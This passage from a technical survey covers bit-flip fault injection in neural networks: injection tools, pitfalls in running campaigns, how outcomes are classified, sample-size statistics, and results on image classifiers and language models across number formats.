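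Instruction-level tools make it harder to tell which part of the network a fault hit. A hook is attached to a named layer, whereas NVBitFI identifies a kernel and an instruction, and many layers use the same kernel. Chai and colleagues located faults by comparing every layer's activations with those of a fault-free run. This method cannot locate a fault that disappears before its layer finishes, so they excluded such faults when comparing the vulnerability of different operations.

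Layer tools can still imitate some lower-level faults if the experimenter knows how those faults change a tensor. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest representing a register fault as one or more flips in one or more activations. They say high-level models run four to six orders of magnitude faster than low-level ones. The accuracy of the imitation depends on the chosen pattern of flips, which has to come from circuit simulations or measurements on real chips.

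### Mistakes that spoil a campaign

Most mistakes in an injector produce plausible numbers and no error message. One useful check is to run the whole campaign with the flips switched off, which should report no corruption.

Language models often fail this check because they normally choose each token at random from the likely candidates. Two fault-free runs can then give different answers, and the difference gets counted as damage. Huang and colleagues avoid this with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the highest-scoring token. Even then, on one set of multiple-choice questions, faults injected after the model had chosen its answer shifted accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. The team attributes this shift to the program that extracts answers from the text, so an effect of that size is not evidence of real damage.

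A second mistake is to leave a corrupted weight in place after its trial. The flips then accumulate, and the corruption rate climbs. With random flips in BF16 weights, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the first 100 hits a top exponent bit, and that one flip may then make almost every later trial fail. Running the model at the end of the campaign without injecting a new fault exposes the problem.

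*SpikeFI* (2024), a tool for networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, uses one hook to change a weight before the layer runs and another to restore it afterwards. In a language model, a real memory fault would also affect every later token, so restoring the weight after one pass would understate the damage. PyTorchALFI lets the user choose whether a weight fault lasts for one image, one batch or a pass through the whole data set.

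A hook in the wrong place often makes a network look more robust than it is. If a program changes a weight in a hook that runs after the layer, the layer has already used the correct weight. An image classifier then appears to mask every fault, while a language model shows no effect until the next token. PyTorch also skips a layer's hooks if the program uses the layer's weights without calling the layer. If a layer appears to mask every fault, the injection may therefore not have worked. MRFI can count the values that differ from the fault-free run, which confirms that a flip took effect even if the final answer stays the same.

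The effect of a fault also depends on whether the tool injects it before or after the activation function. If a sign flip makes a value negative before a rectifier, the rectifier replaces it with zero, but if the flip happens after the rectifier, the next layer receives a negative value that the fault-free network could never produce there. PyTorchFI alters the outputs of convolutions, which usually come before the rectifier, while a tool that alters the output of a TensorFlow layer may act after it. This difference alone can lead two studies of "activation faults" to different results.

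Language models also keep a *key-value cache*, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. An activation error that reaches the cache can affect every later token. An experiment that turns off the cache and recomputes everything misses this effect, so brief faults look milder. If a program reuses one trial's cache in the next, even a fault-free run will repeat the earlier trial's errors. LLMFI passes the cache explicitly from one step to the next. Chai and colleagues assumed that no faults occur in the cache, which kept their test samples independent but left a large store of data untested.

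Other omissions come from the limited set of layers that the tools support. PyTorchALFI injects faults into convolutions and fully connected layers, and locates a weight fault by its layer and its input and output channels. Biases have no input channel, so they don't fit this scheme. The supported layers also exclude batch normalisation, which held the most sensitive parameters in Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues' networks. Experimenters can find such gaps by comparing the number of parameters the injector can reach with the network's total.

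If a program chooses where to inject a fault by picking a layer at random and then a weight within it, each weight in a layer of 1,000 is a thousand times as likely to be chosen as one in a layer of a million. PyTorchALFI can correct for this by choosing layers in proportion to their size. At low error rates, where a run should contain, for example, 0.3 faults on average, rounding to a whole number gives every run zero faults. MRFI can instead draw the number from a Poisson distribution, which gives no faults in 74% of runs, one in 22% and more in the rest.

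The injector has to flip bits in the format the real device would store. Researchers often simulate an INT8 network with floating-point numbers, and flipping a bit in one of those numbers can create a value that no INT8 code represents. MRFI avoids this by converting the values to integers, injecting the fault and converting them back to floating point.

### Tools in use in 2026

LLMFI and NVBit show the clearest signs of current use. Huang et al. released LLMFI's source code with their 2026 paper. NVIDIA calls NVBit a research prototype and does not guarantee support, but Chai et al. and Altenbernd et al. both used it in work published in 2026. NVBit also needs updates for new chips and drivers. The documentation for version 1.7 covers GPUs up to NVIDIA's compute capability 9.2, which includes the Hopper generation but not Blackwell, so owners of newer GPUs need to check later releases.

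The older tools are a riskier choice for new work. As of February 2025, PyTorchFI's code had last changed in July 2024, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. PyTorchALFI contains its own copy of that code, so fixes to PyTorchFI would not reach it automatically. InjectTF requires TensorFlow 1, and Beyer and colleagues had to write a new tool for TensorFlow 2. Mahmoud and colleagues chose Python 3 for PyTorchFI partly because TensorFI used Python 2, which lost official support in January 2020.

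## Classifying outcomes and choosing the number of injections

To calculate a failure rate from fault injection runs, the experimenter has to decide which differences from the fault-free output count as failures and how many runs are enough. The definition of failure alone can change the reported rate more than tenfold.

### Four outcomes and two hardware terms

Most campaigns distinguish four outcomes, which correspond to two terms that hardware engineers use for any computer.

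| Outcome | What the experimenter sees | Hardware term |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The judged output matches the fault-free run | None, since nothing failed |
| Tolerable | The output differs, but the decision that matters stays the same | Silent data corruption (SDC) |
| Critical | The decision changes and nothing signals an error | Silent data corruption (SDC) |
| Crash | The program crashes, hangs or reports an error it cannot correct | Detected failure (DUE) |

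The tolerable class is rarely useful for conventional programs. If one bit of an encrypted message is wrong, the encryption has failed. But a classifier whose score for "truck" drops from 0.60 to 0.59 still labels the picture a truck.

Errors that the system detects and repairs usually count as masked. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) recorded eight types of outcome in small test programs, including processor exceptions and timeouts. It merged "no effect" and "detected and corrected" into one harmless class and the other six into "failure". These two classes are enough to measure how often a program fails, but they don't separate crashes from silent corruptions.

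The software around the network also affects the classification. If a flip turns every score into NaN, a program that checks for NaN stops with an error, and the run counts as a detected failure. Without the check, the same flip is a silent corruption. A carelessly written injector may even record the flip as masked, for example if it tests whether the score changed by more than 10%, because any greater-than comparison with NaN is false.

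### One campaign, several failure rates

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, divided silent corruptions in image classifiers into four overlapping classes:

- SDC-1: the top answer differs from the top answer of the fault-free run.
- SDC-5: the new top answer was not among the top five of the fault-free run.
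- SDC-10%: the score of the top answer differs from the fault-free score by more than 10%.
- SDC-20%: the score differs by more than 20%.

An SDC-5 occurs when the answer that the corrupted network ranks first is not among the fault-free network's top five. It is easy to misread as meaning that the correct answer fell out of the corrupted network's top five.

Suppose a campaign of 1,000 injections gives these results:

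| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Identical output | 900 |
| Same top answer, score changed by up to 10% | 40 |
| Same top answer, score changed by 10% to 20% | 20 |
| Same top answer, score changed by more than 20% | 15 |
| New top answer, from the old top five | 12 |
| New top answer, from outside the old top five | 8 |
| Crash or hang | 5 |

Suppose also that whenever the top answer changed, its score differed from the old top answer's score by more than 20%. The silent corruption rate is then 9.5% if outputs are compared bit by bit, 5.5% under SDC-10%, 3.5% under SDC-20%, 2% under SDC-1 and 0.8% under SDC-5. A paper could report any of these as "the failure rate".

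How much the rates of these classes differ depends on the network. Li and colleagues found similar rates in networks that choose among 1,000 labels, because a new top answer there usually came from outside the old top five and had a very different score. The rates differed widely in a small network with ten labels. SDC-5 was rare there because half of the labels are always in the top five, while the score-based classes were common.

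Comparing outputs bit by bit gave a much larger gap. In AlexNet, which has 1,000 labels, between 1.6% and 19.4% of faults altered bits at the end of the network, depending on the layer they started in. On average, only 5.5% of those faults changed the ranking of the answers.

The right class depends on what the system does with the output. If a car brakes when the score for "pedestrian" exceeds 0.8, a fault that lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.75 prevents it from braking. SDC-1 misses this failure because the top answer is unchanged, but SDC-10% includes it. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a stricter limit, calling a fault "unsafe" if it changed the top answer or moved its score by more than 5%. For a network that finds objects in photographs, they also counted faults that changed the number of objects or their labels, or shifted the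 location of the top-ranked object by more than 5%. Generated text needs different classes because it can be visibly distorted or fluent but subtly wrong.

### Wrong answers and changed answers

The classes above are defined by comparing a corrupted run with a fault-free one, but other studies compare the corrupted run's answer with the correct label. For example, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) decided whether a fault was critical by checking whether the top answer was correct.

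The two methods give different results because networks make mistakes even without faults. Suppose a network normally classifies a certain truck as a car. A bit flip that changes the output to "truck" improves accuracy, while one that changes it to "bus" leaves accuracy the same.

Such lucky corrections can be common. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reports injections into an integer version of LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Flips that corrected existing mistakes offset almost 40% of the new mistakes, leaving a net accuracy loss of 0.06%. The flips therefore made roughly 0.1% of answers wrong and corrected roughly 0.04%. In total, at least 0.14% of answers changed, more than twice the net loss in accuracy.

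The drop in accuracy is a reasonable measure of what users lose on average, but it understates how often hardware faults change the network's predictions, because faults that correct wrong predictions offset faults that make correct ones wrong. Comparing each prediction with the one from the fault-free run avoids this problem and needs no labels.

Faults in weights are also hard to classify because the network uses each weight for every input. A flip that changes the answer for one image out of 10,000 is critical if any changed answer counts. Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023), in *ISimDL*, instead set thresholds for the loss of accuracy over a whole test set. At a threshold of 5%, this flip would count as harmless.

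The test images are also a sample, often a very small one. Ruospo and colleagues' 2025 article used about 9,600 faults for most layers, but only 37 digit images and seven photographs. One photograph of a group of horses raised the share of unsafe faults in the first layer of the object-detection network by 10%. A margin of error that depends only on the number of faults does not account for this variation between images.

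### What the percentage is a percentage of

Two campaigns that define failure the same way can still report different failure rates because they divide by different totals. Li and colleagues counted only *activated* faults, those that reach some state visible to the program. If 300 of the 1,000 flips in the example above had hit values that the program never read again, the 20 changed top answers would be 2% of all injections but 2.9% of the 700 activated faults.

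Stuck-at faults also lower the percentage, because one of the two possible faults for each stored bit matches the value already there. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues report that 1.16% of all possible stuck-at faults in the weights of ResNet-20, an image classifier, led to wrong predictions. Half of all possible faults left the bit unchanged, so the rate for bit flips is about 2.3%.

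Percentages can also mislead when two networks have different amounts of memory. Suppose only the top exponent bit can cause a failure. One random flip in 16 then harms a BF16 network, compared with one in 32 for the same network in FP32. The two versions fail equally often, even though the FP32 percentage is half as large, because the FP32 version stores twice as many bits and so suffers twice as many flips in a given time.

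Schirmeier and colleagues found this mistake in published comparisons of ordinary programs with versions hardened against errors. Hardening usually adds memory or running time, which enlarges the set of possible faults and can lower the failure percentage without preventing any failures. They recommend multiplying the percentage by the number of possible faults and comparing the resulting failure counts.

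### How many injections

Testing every fault is possible only for small networks. Ruospo and colleagues needed about 37 days to inject all 17.2 million stuck-at faults in ResNet-20, and 54 days for the 141 million in MobileNetV2. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion possible single-bit flips. Testing them all would take about 71,000 years at the roughly 20 seconds per trial that Chai and colleagues needed.

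Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, observed that published campaigns on circuits used random samples of faults without stating how reliable the results were. They proposed a way to calculate the sample size, which studies of neural networks later adopted:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

The symbols are:

- n: the number of injections needed
- N: the number of possible faults
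- e: the margin of error as a fraction, so 0.01 means one percentage point either way
- t: a constant for the confidence level, 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%
- p: the expected share of faults that cause a failure

At 95% confidence, about 95 out of 100 such campaigns would give an estimate within the margin of the true rate.

The formula comes from the margin of error for a percentage. A sample of n yes-or-no results has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Sampling without repeats from a population of N multiplies this by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). Setting e equal to t times the reduced standard error and solving for n gives the formula.

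The failure rate p is unknown before the campaign, so most experimenters use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For the 7-billion-weight model with a 1% margin at 95% confidence:

N = 7 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.12 × 10^11

t² p(1 − p) = 1.96² × 0.25 = 0.9604

n = 1.12 × 10^11 / (1 + 0.0001 × 1.12 × 10^11 / 0.9604) ≈ 9,604

The size of the model has little effect on the number of injections required, n. As the number of possible faults, N, grows, n approaches t² p(1 − p)/e², which is 9,604 here. In Ruospo and colleagues' 2025 article, a layer with 153,600 possible faults needed 9,039 injections and one with 205 million needed 9,604.

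The margin e matters far more, because n is proportional to 1/e². A margin of 0.1% takes about 960,000 injections. If each injection takes 20 seconds, a campaign with a 1% margin would last a little over two days, and one with a 0.1% margin would last more than seven months.

### Why a small margin can miss a disaster

A margin of error of one percentage point can be too imprecise, because many failure rates are smaller than that. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, collected estimates from several studies of how often a brief hardware error reaches a vision network's output. The numerical estimates ranged from about 0.09% to 1.6%, and all but two were at or below 0.8%.

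After the campaign, the experimenter can recalculate the margin of error using the measured failure rate instead of the assumed p of 0.5. With 19 failures in 9,604 runs, the estimated rate is 0.2% and the margin is 0.09 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.1% and 0.3%. This range is useful, but its upper end is still nearly three times its lower end.

Ruospo and colleagues' iterative method uses this effect. It starts with a small sample, measures the failure rate and uses that rate to decide how many more faults to inject. In one run on ResNet-20, the first 670 injections gave a failure rate of 1.32%, with a margin of error of 1.14 percentage points at 99% confidence. Another 206 injections brought the margin below one point. The final estimate was 1.28%, close to the exhaustive result of 1.16%. The method needed 980 injections on average, whereas the standard formula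 required 16,625.

The recalculated margin is misleading when no failures occur. The measured p is then 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the estimate looks perfect. An iterative campaign that followed the formula literally would stop at that point. If the true rate were 0.1%, about half of all first batches of 670 would contain no failures.

A better calculation asks which failure rates could plausibly produce n clean runs. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

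(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 3/n. For 9,604 clean runs, the limit is 0.031%, or one flip in 3,200. At that limit, the 7-billion-weight model would still have 35 million harmful bits.

Whether such a rate matters depends on how often flips occur. If a device had one flip a year and one flip in 3,200 were disastrous, it would average one disaster every 3,200 years, but 10,000 such devices would average about three a year. Showing that fewer than one flip in a million is disastrous would take about 3 million runs without a disaster, or almost two years at 20 seconds each.

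### Sampling by layer and by bit

A random sample of bit flips across a whole network estimates the overall failure rate correctly, even though some flips are much more harmful than others. The same sample is less reliable for ranking layers or bit positions. Each layer receives injections in proportion to its size, so a small layer may get almost none.

In ResNet-20, a sample of 16,625 faults gives a 1% margin of error for the whole network at 99% confidence, but only 27 of those faults fall in the first layer. Even if all 27 were harmless, the layer's failure rate could still be as high as 10%.

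The remedy is *stratified sampling*, which divides the faults into groups and applies the formula to each group separately. Ruospo and colleagues (2023) grouped faults by layer and then by bit position. It is then reasonable to assume that faults in the same group are about equally likely to cause a failure. This method requires many injections because every group needs its own sample. For example, the first layer has only 864 stuck-at faults for each bit position, and the formula requires injecting 821 of them.

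To reduce the number of injections, they replaced p = 0.5 with an estimate for each bit position. They calculated how far a flip in that position moves the network's weights on average, accounting for how often the bit is 0 or 1, and rescaled these distances to values of p between 0 and 0.5. Low mantissa bits, which barely change a weight, received a p near 0 and therefore few injections.

All the sampling plans in the table were designed for a 1% error margin at 99% confidence on ResNet-20. The last column gives the error margin averaged over the layers.

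| Sampling plan | Injections | Share of all faults | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | about 0.1% | 1.57% |
| By layer | 307,650 | 1.79% | 0.19% |
| By layer and bit, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 28.45% | 0.06% |
| By layer and bit, p estimated from the weights | 207,837 | 1.21% | 0.08% |
| Every fault | 17,174,144 | 100% | None |

On MobileNetV2, the plan with estimated p needed 0.55% of the faults and had an average margin of 0.008%. The team checked the estimates for both networks against exhaustive injection, which few sampling studies have done.

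The method assumes that a larger numerical change makes a failure more likely, which is consistent with the arithmetic of floating-point weights. But if the assumption is wrong for some bit position, the campaign will have few injections there to reveal the error. The exhaustive checks rule out a serious problem in two small image classifiers with FP32 weights, but not in language models, where a modest change to one weight can be disastrous if a very large activation multiplies it.

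### Choosing flips that are likely to matter

Under uniform sampling, most injected flips are harmless. *Importance sampling* more often selects flips suspected of being harmful. Colucci and colleagues' tool ISimDL ranks weights and activations by their gradients. It ranks individual bits in the same way, by writing a floating-point value as a function of its 32 bits and calculating how sensitive the value is to each. It is then more likely to select higher-ranked bits.

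The team tested ISimDL on two image classifiers, each trained on two data sets. Within the first 100 injections, 59.4% of the chosen faults were critical. For faults in weights, the critical share was up to 15 times that of uniform sampling. The advantage depended on the network. In VGG11, a simpler rule that doubled the importance given to each successive bit did better than the gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of a flip that multiplies a number by 10^38 well.

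The tool selected those faults for being dangerous, so 59.4% is not the failure rate under uniform sampling. To get that rate, the experimenter has to weight each result by the probability of its fault under uniform sampling, divided by the probability that the tool picks it. Suppose a tool flips the top exponent bit of BF16 weights half the time, and those flips always cause failures while others never do. The raw failure rate is 50%. The top exponent bit is one of 16, so each of its results gets a weight of (1/16)/(1/2) = 1/8, and the corrected rate is 6.25%.

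Colucci and colleagues compared ISimDL with random sampling but not with exhaustive injection, so their results show that it finds critical faults quickly but not how many it misses. They trained a network to tolerate the faults it found, and speed matters more for that task than an unbiased estimate of the critical fault rate.

*TreeFI*, published in September 2026, also concentrates on informative flips but corrects for having selected them. It groups faults by the value they corrupt as well as by layer and bit, because the effect of flipping a bit depends on the value it belongs to. Treating all flips in one bit position as a single group therefore wastes injections.

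For each layer and bit position, the program records how often each value occurs in fault-free runs. A *regression tree*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a range at the most informative point, divides the values into at most about 15 intervals with similar flip sizes. Each interval k then gets a share of the injections proportional to

W_k × √(r_k(1 − r_k))

where W_k is the fraction of values in the interval and r_k is a risk score between 0 and 1, calculated from the average size of the flip. The square root is largest at r_k = 0.5, so the most injections go to common values whose outcome is hard to predict. Finally, the program multiplies each interval's measured failure rate by W_k and adds up the results. This step prevents the uneven sampling from distorting the overall rate.

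The strongest evidence for TreeFI comes from ResNet8, a network small enough for all 9.4 million chosen activation faults to be tested. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for Ruospo and colleagues' 2023 method. It identified the same vulnerable layers and bits as exhaustive injection, and its average errors stayed within the 1% target.

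The largest reduction in injections, 72-fold, was on DeiT-Small, an image network built like a language model. Exhaustive injection was not feasible on that network, so the true rates are unknown. Reductions for weights were smaller, between 6-fold and 18-fold, because weights vary less than activations. When the risk score was set to switch too abruptly from low to high, many configurations missed the 1% target on ResNet8 because they assigned too few injections to intervals classed as safe or certain to fail.

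### A random scan in which one trial in twenty collapsed

Flipping many bits in the same run is another way to search for rare catastrophic failures. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) did this in 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model. In each trial, each bit of the INT8 weights in the model's linear layers had a 3 × 10^−4 probability of being flipped. Those layers contain about 85 million weights, so an average trial flipped about 200,000 bits.

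Liu and Chen measured the damage by *perplexity*, which describes how badly a model predicts real text. A model that guessed evenly among 100 tokens at every step would score 100, and they counted any score above 100 as a collapse. Most trials stayed near the normal score, but 26 collapsed, and the worst reached 6,442. At this bit error rate, the collapse rate per trial (not per flip) was 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 7.5%.

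The average perplexity would not have revealed this pattern. The worst trial alone raises the mean over 500 trials by about 13 points, and slight damage in every trial could raise it by the same amount. An operator would respond differently to a model that is always a little worse than to one that usually works but occasionally produces nonsense.

Liu and Chen then took representative collapsed trials, narrowed down which flipped bits might be responsible, and replayed those one at a time. In some cases a single bit reproduced the collapse. The bits they traced belonged to weights that multiply activation channel 706, which reaches a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. The same error in a weight therefore does at least 30 times as much damage there as in a typical channel.

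If every collapse came from one bit acting alone, roughly 180 harmful bits among the 680 million in these layers would explain the 5.2% rate. A random single flip would hit one of them about once in 4 million tries, so a standard campaign of 9,604 single flips would have only a 0.25% chance of causing even one collapse. The true number of harmful bits could be different, because Liu and Chen did not trace every collapse and some may have needed several flips together.

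Among larger models in the same test, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in 34 of 1,000 trials and Llama-2-7B in 1 of 1,000, although both received about 15.6 million flips per trial. The number of flips alone is therefore a poor predictor of collapse.

Liu and Chen also tested a defence that spreads large activations over many channels, and saw no collapses in 1,000 trials on any of four models. They note that this does not prove the risk is zero. By the 3/n rule, the collapse rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The fall from 34 collapses to none on Qwen2.5-7B is strong evidence that the defence works. Llama-2-7B's fall from one to none is weak evidence, since a model with a true collapse rate of 0.1% would have no collapses in 1,000 trials 37% of the time. Its worst perplexity, which fell from 934 to 6.4, is more informative.

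## Experiments on image-recognition networks

Much of the early evidence on bit flips comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to run many thousands of times. Some experiments flip a single bit in each run. Others give every bit in the network the same probability of flipping, called the *bit error rate* (BER). At a BER of one in a million, a network with one million 16-bit weights gets 16 flips on average, and one with 100 million weights gets 1,600. Accuracy after a single flip therefore can't be compared with accuracy at a given BER, even for the same network.

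### Single flips inside an accelerator

Researchers used to believe that neural networks' tolerance of small disturbances would also protect them from hardware errors, according to a 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues. The team's 2017 experiments were among the first to test this on *accelerators*, chips designed for neural networks. They modelled transient faults that flip one bit, either in a latch, which holds a value for a single arithmetic step, or in a buffer, which keeps a value for repeated use. They had no access to the chips' circuit designs, so they modified a software simulator of the network and matched each line of its code to a hardware component. They did not model faults in the control circuits.

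In one study, researchers injected 3,000 bit flips per latch, one per run, into four classifiers in six number formats, and counted a failure whenever the top answer changed. In AlexNet, 0.38% of latch flips caused a failure with 32-bit floating point (FP32). The researchers also tested 32-bit *fixed-point* formats, which store numbers as integers with the binary point in a set place. The failure rate was 7.19% with 21 bits before the point and 10 after it, but about 0.03%, or 240 times lower, with 5 bits before the point and 26 after it.

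The cause is the range of values each format can represent. Flipping bit 30 changes a value by about a million in a format with 21 integer bits, but by only 16 in one with 5. In CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, this flip changed the top answer 26.65% of the time in the wide-range format and 0.22% of the time in the narrow-range one. In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to cause failures, and flips from 0 to 1 were more harmful than flips from 1 to 0.

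In AlexNet with FP16, 84% of bit flips never reached the last layer because they were erased by rectifiers or by *pooling* steps, which keep only the largest value in each small area. Buffer faults followed similar patterns but were usually more harmful, since a buffer supplies the same wrong value to many calculations. In Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, some buffers raised the estimated failure rate more than a hundredfold. Without protection, Eyeriss could exceed the limit for a car's entire chip, 10 failures per billion hours, by orders of magnitude. That estimate relies on a flip rate the team extrapolated from an older manufacturing process.

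### The half of all weights that can ruin a network

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped bits in stored FP32 parameters and left each flip in place while the network classified a whole set of test images. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits reduced accuracy by more than a tenth, for example from 90% to below 81%. In eight small networks that read handwritten digits, they tested every bit, or about 11.5 million flips. They used shortcuts for the larger networks. In the five largest, they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters and averaged the results of five such samples.

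In 18 of the 19 networks, 40% to 51% of parameters were vulnerable. The share is close to half because a huge negative weight usually produces a negative activation, which the rectifier sets to zero. In the remaining network, the team had replaced the rectifier with a function that lets negative values through, and 99% of parameters were vulnerable.

The direction of the flip mattered even more. Hong and colleagues counted harmful flips in both directions for five networks, and all 1.56 million were from 0 to 1, which increases the exponent.

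A vulnerable parameter usually has only one dangerous bit, so these results do not mean that half of all random flips are harmful. The base digit network, for example, had 10,972 vulnerable parameters and 11,019 harmful flips. In the version of VGG16 with 1,000 labels, 42.1% of flips in the top exponent bit were harmful, so a flip in a random bit has at least a 1.3% chance of being harmful. This figure is not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' rates, which measure how often a fault changes the answer for one image.

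### Why some layers have another sensitive bit

The top exponent bit causes most of the damage, but in some layers a lower exponent bit is also dangerous. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) explained why in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, using an FP32 network that labels every pixel of a road scene. They injected 155,000 single bit flips, 1,550 into each set of parameters, and measured the share of pixels whose label changed in ten test images.

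A flip below the top exponent bit can raise a very small value to between 1 and 2. This happens when the seven lower exponent bits contain a single 0 and the flip turns it into a 1. The position of that 0 depends on the value:

| Value | Stored exponent | Bit that flips | New exponent | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.107 | 01111011 | 25 | 01111111 | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 01110111 | 26 | 01111111 | 1.28 |
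| 0.00002 | 01101111 | 27 | 01111111 | 1.31 |

The first value is an actual bias from the last layer of a reduced version of the network. The flip multiplies it by 16.

Flips in a lower exponent bit cause noticeably more errors when several parameters in a layer have their 0 at that bit and the layer's activations are small enough for a change of about 1 to matter. In one layer, with activations from −3.4 to 4.9, 4 of the 26 biases had their only 0 at bit 27, and flips there caused a clear peak in errors. Another layer had 10 such biases, but its activations ranged from −9.0 to 6.9, and flips at bit 27 caused no such peak. In the network's first layer, whose activations stayed between −2.6 and 2.2, even flips that increased a bias but left it below 1 could change labels.

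The team could also predict some results from the parameters alone. The last layer has six biases, one per label. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive bias makes the network assign that label to every pixel, while the same flip in a negative bias makes the label disappear. The team used how often the network normally predicts each label to calculate that these flips would change 37% of pixel labels on average, and the injections changed 34%.

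In their 2025 comparison of activation functions, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used the same kind of network, fault model and measure. On average, a flip changed 4.21% of labels with the rectifier, 2.55% with the sigmoid and 2.30% with the hard sigmoid, which approximates the sigmoid with straight lines. Small sets of parameters received as many flips as large ones, so these averages are not the expected damage from a random flip.

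Bounded functions also had drawbacks. Before any compression, the rectifier network labelled scenes more accurately than the sigmoid and hard sigmoid networks. It was also faster on the team's embedded board, processing 22.7 images per second, compared with 19.8 for the hard sigmoid and 0.6 for the sigmoid, which the board's accelerator could not compute.

The number format made a larger difference. After the team removed most of the rectifier network's parameters, a bit flip changed 6.16% of labels on average. Converting this smaller network to integers reduced the average to 0.76%. The 8-bit weights were no longer sensitive to flips, but the 32-bit biases were, because their range was much wider.

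### Posits

*Posits* are an alternative to floating-point numbers in which a variable-length field, the *regime*, largely sets the number's scale. In *Bi-LORD*, Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues (2025) compared 32-bit posits with FP32 in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. They flipped one bit of a stored parameter per run, 19,200 times in FP32 and 8,200 times in posits, and measured accuracy on 500 images. In FP32, almost all the damage came from bit 30, where at least half of the flips reduced accuracy significantly. In posits, bits 31 and 30 were both dangerous, and flips elsewhere occasionally caused a large loss, more often than in FP32.

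Bit 31 is the sign bit, and flipping it is almost harmless in FP32. In a posit, the flip also reverses the sign of the exponent. By the format's formulas, a posit weight of 0.1 becomes −11.2 after a flip in bit 31 and 38.4 after a flip in bit 30. In FP32, the same flips give −0.1 and about 3.4 × 10^37. For a typical weight, posits therefore make the worst error far smaller, but more of their bits can cause a harmful error.

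*An Investigation on Inherent Robustness of Posit Data Representation* (2021) reported results more favourable to posits. Exhaustive bit flips in 32-bit numbers produced NaN in more than 4% of floating-point cases, while the posit equivalent of NaN appeared only 31 times. However, that test weighted all bit patterns equally. LeNet-5's parameters all had magnitudes below 1, where no single flip can produce a NaN, so posits do not have this advantage in that network.

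### Experiments that set an error rate

*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) studied lasting memory faults in six fixed-point networks, five for images and one for speech. It flipped stored bits at random and raised the bit error rate step by step to find the highest rate that did not increase classification error. Its layer-by-layer tests of a small network used 150 random fault patterns at each rate.

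With 16-bit weights, the highest harmless rate was 1,500 times as high in a small LeNet as in VGG16. Much of that gap comes from the networks' sizes, because the same BER causes far more flips in a larger network. Multiplying each rate by the number of weight bits gives the average number of flips:

| Network | Weights | Weight bits | Highest harmless BER | Average flips at that BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
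| LeNet (convolutional) | 0.6 million | 9.6 million | 6 × 10^−6 | about 58 |
| VGG16 | 135 million | 2.2 billion | 4 × 10^−9 | about 9 |

Measured in flips, the difference is only about sevenfold, though VGG16 is still the more fragile.

As in Li and colleagues' experiments, number formats with more range than the network needed made it less resilient to bit flips. Another LeNet tolerated ten times the bit error rate with 2 integer bits and 6 fractional bits than it did with 3 and 13. Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion from permanent weight faults in LeNet-5 in *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation*.

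Tolerance also varied up to 2,781-fold between layers of the same network, which matters for deciding what to protect. In the two largest networks, activations tolerated up to 50 times the bit error rate that weights did. Reagen and colleagues attribute this to convolutions applying each weight across the whole image, so that a wrong weight affects many more results than a wrong activation.

As in Liu and Chen's random scan, a few fault patterns did much more damage than the rest. At a bit error rate of one in a thousand, the convolutional LeNet misclassified 12.2% of images on average over 100 patterns, but the median was 6.8%.

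Reagen and colleagues also checked their simulation against a real accelerator, lowering its memory voltage to corrupt the weights. For a three-layer digit classifier, the simulated and measured classification errors differed by 12% on average. This is direct evidence that uniform random flips in software can reproduce the effect of real memory faults. But the simulation used error rates measured on the chip, and the test covered only weight memory in one small network.

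In *Fault Robustness of Custom Floating-Point and Integer Formats* (2026), Haripriya and Tudu compared fourteen low-precision formats in MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18. They simulated random memory faults that flip several bits and measured the loss of accuracy on three image datasets. Among the floating-point formats, the width of the exponent field affected accuracy loss the most.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Average worst-case accuracy loss from exponent faults |
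|---|---|---|---|
| E4M11 | 4 | 11 | 6.1% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 34.6% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 36.2% |

FP16 and BF16 are almost equally fragile, even though BF16 has three more exponent bits, while removing one exponent bit from FP16 (giving E4M11) prevents most of the damage. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.05 into 12.8 in E4M11, about 3,300 in FP16 and 1.7 × 10^37 in BF16. A weight of 3,300 probably already overwhelms the other terms in a sum, so an even larger one does little more harm.

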